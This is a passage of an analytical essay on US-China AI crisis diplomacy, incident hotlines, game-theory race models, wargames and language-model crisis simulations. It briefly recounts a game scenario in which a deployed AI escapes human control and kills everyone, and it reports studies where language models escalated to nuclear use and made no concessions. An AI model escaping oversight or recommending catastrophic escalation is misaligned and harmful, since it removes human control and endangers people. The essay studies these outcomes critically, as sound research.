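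The caller also has to know what happened, and finding out took OpenAI days in the Hugging Face case. Jiang's hotline would let a government say it was still investigating, but that answer may not satisfy a rival with minutes to decide.

Past experience with hotlines is discouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. A new line would be much more useful if the officers answering it already had permission to share basic facts.

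The shared definition would be most useful before a crisis. Jiang worries that both countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. One might require an officer to examine the evidence, while the other might accept an officer having ten seconds to press a button. A definition could rule out the second arrangement on paper, but it would be as hard to police as the alarm rules that worried Schelling.

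### From the September channel to Shenzhen

Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when Reuters reported on them. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could serve the same purpose as Jiang's hotline and would face the same delays. The talks could help by settling in advance who may call and what evidence the caller should offer.

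The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). According to the same report, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but Xinhua uses the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade and crime. The report does not mention the incident channel or any agreement about military AI.

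The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described such an agreement the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, another Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These promises differ, because the first would apply to a ship's automatic defence against missiles and the second probably would not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

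Xi's public remarks are consistent with Bessent's account, so the leaders may well have reached an understanding. It is a weak signal, though, because either side could break it with almost no consequences. Neither side has a text to quote, and only one has described the military pledge in public. In a crisis, the understanding might reassure a leader who feared that the other side had handed a whole campaign to computers. It would not prevent a chain of small automated responses, because each side could say that none of them was a major operation.

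Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The two governments could work through such scenarios together to find out whether they mean the same thing by human control.

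Regular meetings have some value even without a written agreement. Patell and Guest argue that continued diplomacy helps with the problem of changing governments, because each meeting gives fresh evidence of what the other side wants. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Shenzhen meeting was the leaders' third of the year and that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. But the United States had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before it, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. If Mueller is right that actions count for more than words, Chinese officials will have paid at least as much attention to the chip restrictions as to the meeting.

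## What game models, exercises and simulations can show

No government has yet faced an open crisis over superintelligence, so researchers have to use invented ones to study how one might unfold. Game theorists write down payoffs and work out what rational governments would do. Exercise designers give officials a fictional emergency and observe how they debate it. More recently, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. With all these methods, part of the result comes from what the designers put in, and it takes some care to separate that part from the rest.

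### A model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single decision by two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

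A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The outcome depends on whether the extra chance of winning is worth more than the danger. If

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the left side is smaller than c, the countries are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither gains by breaking it, but so is a race.

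Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 60, or 12, and the payoffs for a small and a large danger are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 77 | 62 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 53 | 38 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 65 | 50 |

With c at 5, accelerating beats the baseline whatever the other country does, so both countries race and each gets 65 instead of the 70 it would get if both held back. With c at 20, a country does better to race only if it expects the other to race.

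Restraint also requires a lot of trust. With c at 20, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will too. This threshold is the gain from accelerating (12) divided by the danger (c), so it would rise to 92 per cent if c were 13. Moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game therefore makes restraint possible without making it likely. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect cooperation to last only if the two countries can verify what the other is doing.

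### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In this model, a country should always answer acceleration with acceleration, however large c is, because both countries lose c in full as soon as one accelerates and the second adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If both countries instead lost 20 when one accelerated and 35 when both did, a country facing a racing rival would get 38 by holding back and only 35 by joining in. It should then hold back whatever the rival does, so neither country would race.

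If the harm is 5 with one country racing and 20 with two, the game becomes chicken, in which each country wants to be the only one to race. A country gets 77 by racing against a cautious rival, but against a racing rival it gets 53 by holding back and 50 by racing. Abraham and colleagues consider the conditions for chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but that is true only if the second racer adds no danger. They describe the model as mathematically neutral. The algebra is neutral, but whether one country's racing leads the other to race depends largely on how much danger the second racer is assumed to add.

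The results also depend on the two countries being alike and knowing each other's payoffs. Suppose one government puts c at 20 and the other puts it at 5. The second, less worried government accelerates whatever the first does, so the first accelerates too. If the worried government does not know which view its rival holds and thinks the two equally likely, it can be at most 50 per cent sure that the rival will hold back, and it needs to be 60 per cent sure. It may therefore race against an equally worried rival, much as Schelling's householder may shoot a burglar who only wants to leave. With four rivals that chose independently, and if the threshold stayed at 60 per cent, a government would have to be about 88 per cent sure that each would hold back.

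Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with both earning smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. If each can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is probably some way off. For illustration, c stays at 5, both countries earn 3 a round at the baseline pace and 2 a round when both race, and a country racing alone earns 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, holding back is worth 97 in total and accelerating is worth 86. If the chance is 50 per cent, the totals are 73 and 74, and restraint collapses because too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat of lost returns to deter acceleration.

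A country can punish acceleration only if it notices it, and as the dispute over MAIM showed, a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing. Racing in this version also affects who reaches AGI first but not when, which is odd in a model of acceleration. If racing did bring AGI closer, a country that began to race would also shorten the future that makes restraint worthwhile.

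### When sabotage is one of the moves

The countries in that model can only speed up or hold back, whereas the declining state in the two-period model of preventive war could attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the United States and China the option of sabotage. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is sabotage, so both sabotage.

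In a game played once with simultaneous moves, neither country can make its behaviour depend on the other's, so neither can make a threat, and both do the damage. MAIM's proposers want a different outcome, in which the threat of damage is enough.

Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. A build-up of dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, could restore cooperation, at least on stopping the spread of AGI. Some invented payoffs show how. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side, sabotaging a cooperative rival 4, mutual sabotage 1 and being the only victim 0. Sabotage is then better whatever the rival does. If every outcome except mutual cooperation also creates a shared danger that lowers each side's payoff by 2, sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth only 2, so mutual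 cooperation is stable. Mutual sabotage is also stable, because it is worth −1 to each side and cooperating alone would be worth −2.

Both RAND papers find that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation stable, but they differ on repetition, which helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model and hurts it in Root's. Either result can be right, depending on how one round affects the next. Repetition helps if each round starts on equal terms, because a country that cheats in one round faces punishment in the next. If a successful attack instead leaves the victim weaker in the next round, waiting is dangerous and repetition rewards whoever attacks first. Rivalry over AI probably has some of both, and mathematics alone cannot determine how much of each.

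Such models are most useful for testing arguments. The model shows that two governments can get stuck in a race they both regret even when they share a catastrophic risk, so anyone who claims that such a risk will make them cooperate has to explain why this would not happen. But nobody has measured A, B or c, and a model cannot be used to find out what governments believe about them.

### Two Moonshots

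RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to showing those beliefs. For about two hours, participants act as senior advisers to the American president and recommend a response to a crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 people per run. He says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

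Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe the Two Moonshots scenario in another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports. It starts with an American intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

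Over six runs, players realised they had to judge technical claims from both sides of the Pacific, and they wanted the government to have the expertise to do so. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw ways to give American laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Beyond that, the players disagreed, and their recommendations depended on what they believed AGI would do. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

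In terms of RAND's game model, these people could not agree on the payoffs, A − B and c, even though they had the same briefing and served the same president. Their disagreement is good evidence against the simple model's assumption that two rival governments would assess the payoffs the same way.

The exercise is much weaker evidence of what a government would do. All the players were on the American side, as in the Robot Insurgency exercise, so no Chinese team could explain what the moonshot was for or react to the American response. The exercise ended with a recommendation, and the players did not have to face its consequences. Six runs are also too few to rule much out. If none of the six groups had chosen sabotage, for example, the true share of groups that would choose it could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Other exercises in the series are similar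 in size. Viral Uplift, an exercise about an AI-generated virus, had 119 participants in ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in the late 2010s, people play the rival actors. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, usually in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort along a fixed "technology tree". All teams commit to their choices at the same time, and a team can keep a move secret from everyone else except the facilitator.

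Across repeated plays of the game, companies usually developed AI faster than governments could regulate it, and most policies reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Teams' international agreements were often fragile, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers also found that companies told governments they put safety first but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

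TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In a turn when human-level AI was close, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

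The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, decided that the export ban raised the risk of invasion, and he warned the players that catastrophe was only a matter of time if they kept neglecting safety. TIME points out that the nonprofit behind the game expects very powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and that the game's rules reflect this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The finding that companies outpace governments is therefore partly a result of the game's design. The teams' free choices, such as hiding a move or attacking a leader, are more informative, though even here players respond to the odds they expect the facilitator to give them.

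The evidence behind the patterns is also thin in places. The three facilitators who ran the games also helped design them and write the article. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. Only 17 of the 43 games have written records on a standard form. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes that risk very seriously.

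Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and the game is mainly meant for teaching. It is useful for finding strategies that a two-country model leaves out, such as a company misleading its own government, but it provides little evidence of how common those strategies would be.

### Language models as leaders

In an early study of language models in crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five publicly available models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight nations, while another model determined the consequences of their actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start, and that all five models escalated although they had peaceful options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.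 Violent or nuclear actions were rare but occurred with most of the models. Rivera and colleagues scored escalation over time so that others could compare models in the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has since adapted their design to measure legal and moral risks.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes a much more detailed test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with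 a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of its games in which each model went further:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
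| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column rest on very few cases. If both sides of a model's game against itself count, each model appears 14 times, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen something less extreme and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in its one case. Claude had none, but zero cases in 14 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 19 per cent.

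GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons in about one game in six and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. This is roughly what game theory predicts, since a reputation for restraint has no value on a known last turn. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. At least one of the accidental wars also happened on the final turn of a deadline game, so chance may have contributed to these results.

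Eight of the 30 options open to the models were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that deterrence works poorly.

### Leaders, advisers or prompts

There are good reasons not to take these models' behavior at face value as evidence about human leaders. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by each giving something up, which none of these models did. When *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive, according to Payne. They were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and hardly took into account differences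 between opponents. *Human vs. Machine* reports that the problem arose before language models, when the American military first tried replacing human players with computer models and play became more "rational" and nuclear use more frequent.

Payne's games also produced a winner every time, even when they ended in nuclear strikes. In an all-out exchange between real powers with secure second-strike forces, no one would win. The choices of a player trying to win under rules that allow nuclear victory therefore provide little evidence about deterrence between states that know such a victory is impossible.

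Other experiments suggest that the set-up explains much of the behaviour. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), language models chose between negotiating, matching the other side and escalating in short geopolitical scenarios. They escalated once in over 700 decisions. They took more risks when the situation was worded as a loss, but usually went no further than matching the other side. The paper calls the earlier warnings about escalation "overly simplistic". The opposite conclusion could also be too simple, since a single choice among three options gives a model little chance to escalate step by step. The two studies used different tasks, and either one alone would give a misleading picture of how language models behave.

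*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a cleaner way to isolate the effect of wording. Nine models each advise a fictional country in a ten-round game, but they decide only the last round. The researchers write the first nine rounds of escalation in advance and vary only the language of the prompt between versions. The strategic problem is identical, so a systematic difference between, say, the English and Japanese versions must come from the language. Framing matters too, and the researchers present the decision as a move in an academic game because this gets all nine models to take part. The game also rewards a launch, because only the adviser's country has nuclear weapons and using them wins outright.

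Simulations are most informative about AI advisers, because they test the model itself instead of using it as a substitute for a person. A ministry that plans to use a particular model should want to know whether that model recommends nuclear use when a deadline approaches. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* raises the related problem that two governments might sign an agreement and then each consult its own AI in a crisis, when nobody has a method to verify that an advanced model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation.

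Even so, the models in these studies mostly act as leaders, with no one questioning them, whereas an AI adviser's influence depends on the officials who read its advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews fears that planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A simulation without human planners cannot test whether they will. Such a simulation would also have missed the error behind the reported boarding operation of 2026, because the chatbot got a fact wrong rather than recommending force.

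### Comparing the tools

| | What it can establish | Repeatability | Players | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's acceleration model | Whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions | Exact | Two identical countries | None |
| Two Moonshots | What American advisers would ask and argue about | Six runs, with a new group of people needed for each | One government | Claims about AI that players have to judge |
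| Intelligence Rising | What people try when rivals can respond | 43 games, which depend on the facilitator's judgement | Usually four teams, including companies | Secret moves |
| Payne's simulation | How certain models act under certain instructions | Cheap, while the models remain available | Two | Private actions and unexplained accidents |

Methods that are easier to repeat tend to be less valid. A thousand more games would show precisely how GPT-5.2 plays Payne's game, but not how a president would play it. Results about a model also go out of date quickly. None of the three models Payne tested is still its developer's leading system, so anyone buying an AI adviser today would have to run the tests again.

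None of these designs handles hidden capability well. In Abraham and colleagues' model, nothing is hidden. Payne's players hide their intentions, not a capability such as a research model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. Two Moonshots raises the question of hidden capability but gives players no opponent who might be bluffing. Intelligence Rising comes closest, because a team can build a capability in secret while the others guess what it has, and the facilitator knows the truth. However, the published account reports general impressions, not how often the guesses were right.

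### A better design

A game model can show researchers what to vary in an exercise. In the coordination game above, a government's choice depended on whether it was more than 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. Researchers could therefore give many groups the same scenario and vary only the evidence of the rival's restraint. The cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players used this approach.

By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 groups in each condition to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of groups that recommend an attack. Most exercises have had fewer runs than that. Girven counted 52 runs spread over nine crisis scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. That spread was sensible for preparing officials, but it left too few runs of each scenario to measure the effect of any one change.

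The rival's project should also sometimes be harmless. People who sign up for a crisis exercise expect a crisis, so they have reason to believe an alarm they might doubt at work. If the organisers decided at random whether the rival was close to a breakthrough, they could count both false alarms and missed threats. A real team should play the rival, with its own goals and its own doubts about the other side. Other teams should play at least one more state, and companies that know more about their models than their governments do.

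Before it moves, each team should write down what it thinks its rivals have built and how sure it is. Payne's models had to make forecasts before acting, which let him compare those forecasts with what happened. Human exercises could do the same with almost no extra effort. Referees who did not design the game should use written rules to decide whether an action succeeds, and the organisers should publish the record of every run, including the uneventful ones.

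Language models would be most useful for testing a game before people play it. Researchers could cheaply run thousands of games to find out which details change the outcome, then spend their limited time with officials on those details. They would have to vary the language the game is written in, the wording and the order of the options, and discard any result that doesn't survive these changes. The rules should also make concessions worth considering and all-out nuclear war a loss for both sides.

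Testing an AI adviser requires human participants. Researchers could give every group the same false claim about a rival's capability. Half the groups would read it in a human analyst's report and the rest in a chatbot's. The researchers would then count how many groups include the claim in their recommendation to the president. If the true rates were 10 and 30 per cent, about 60 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.
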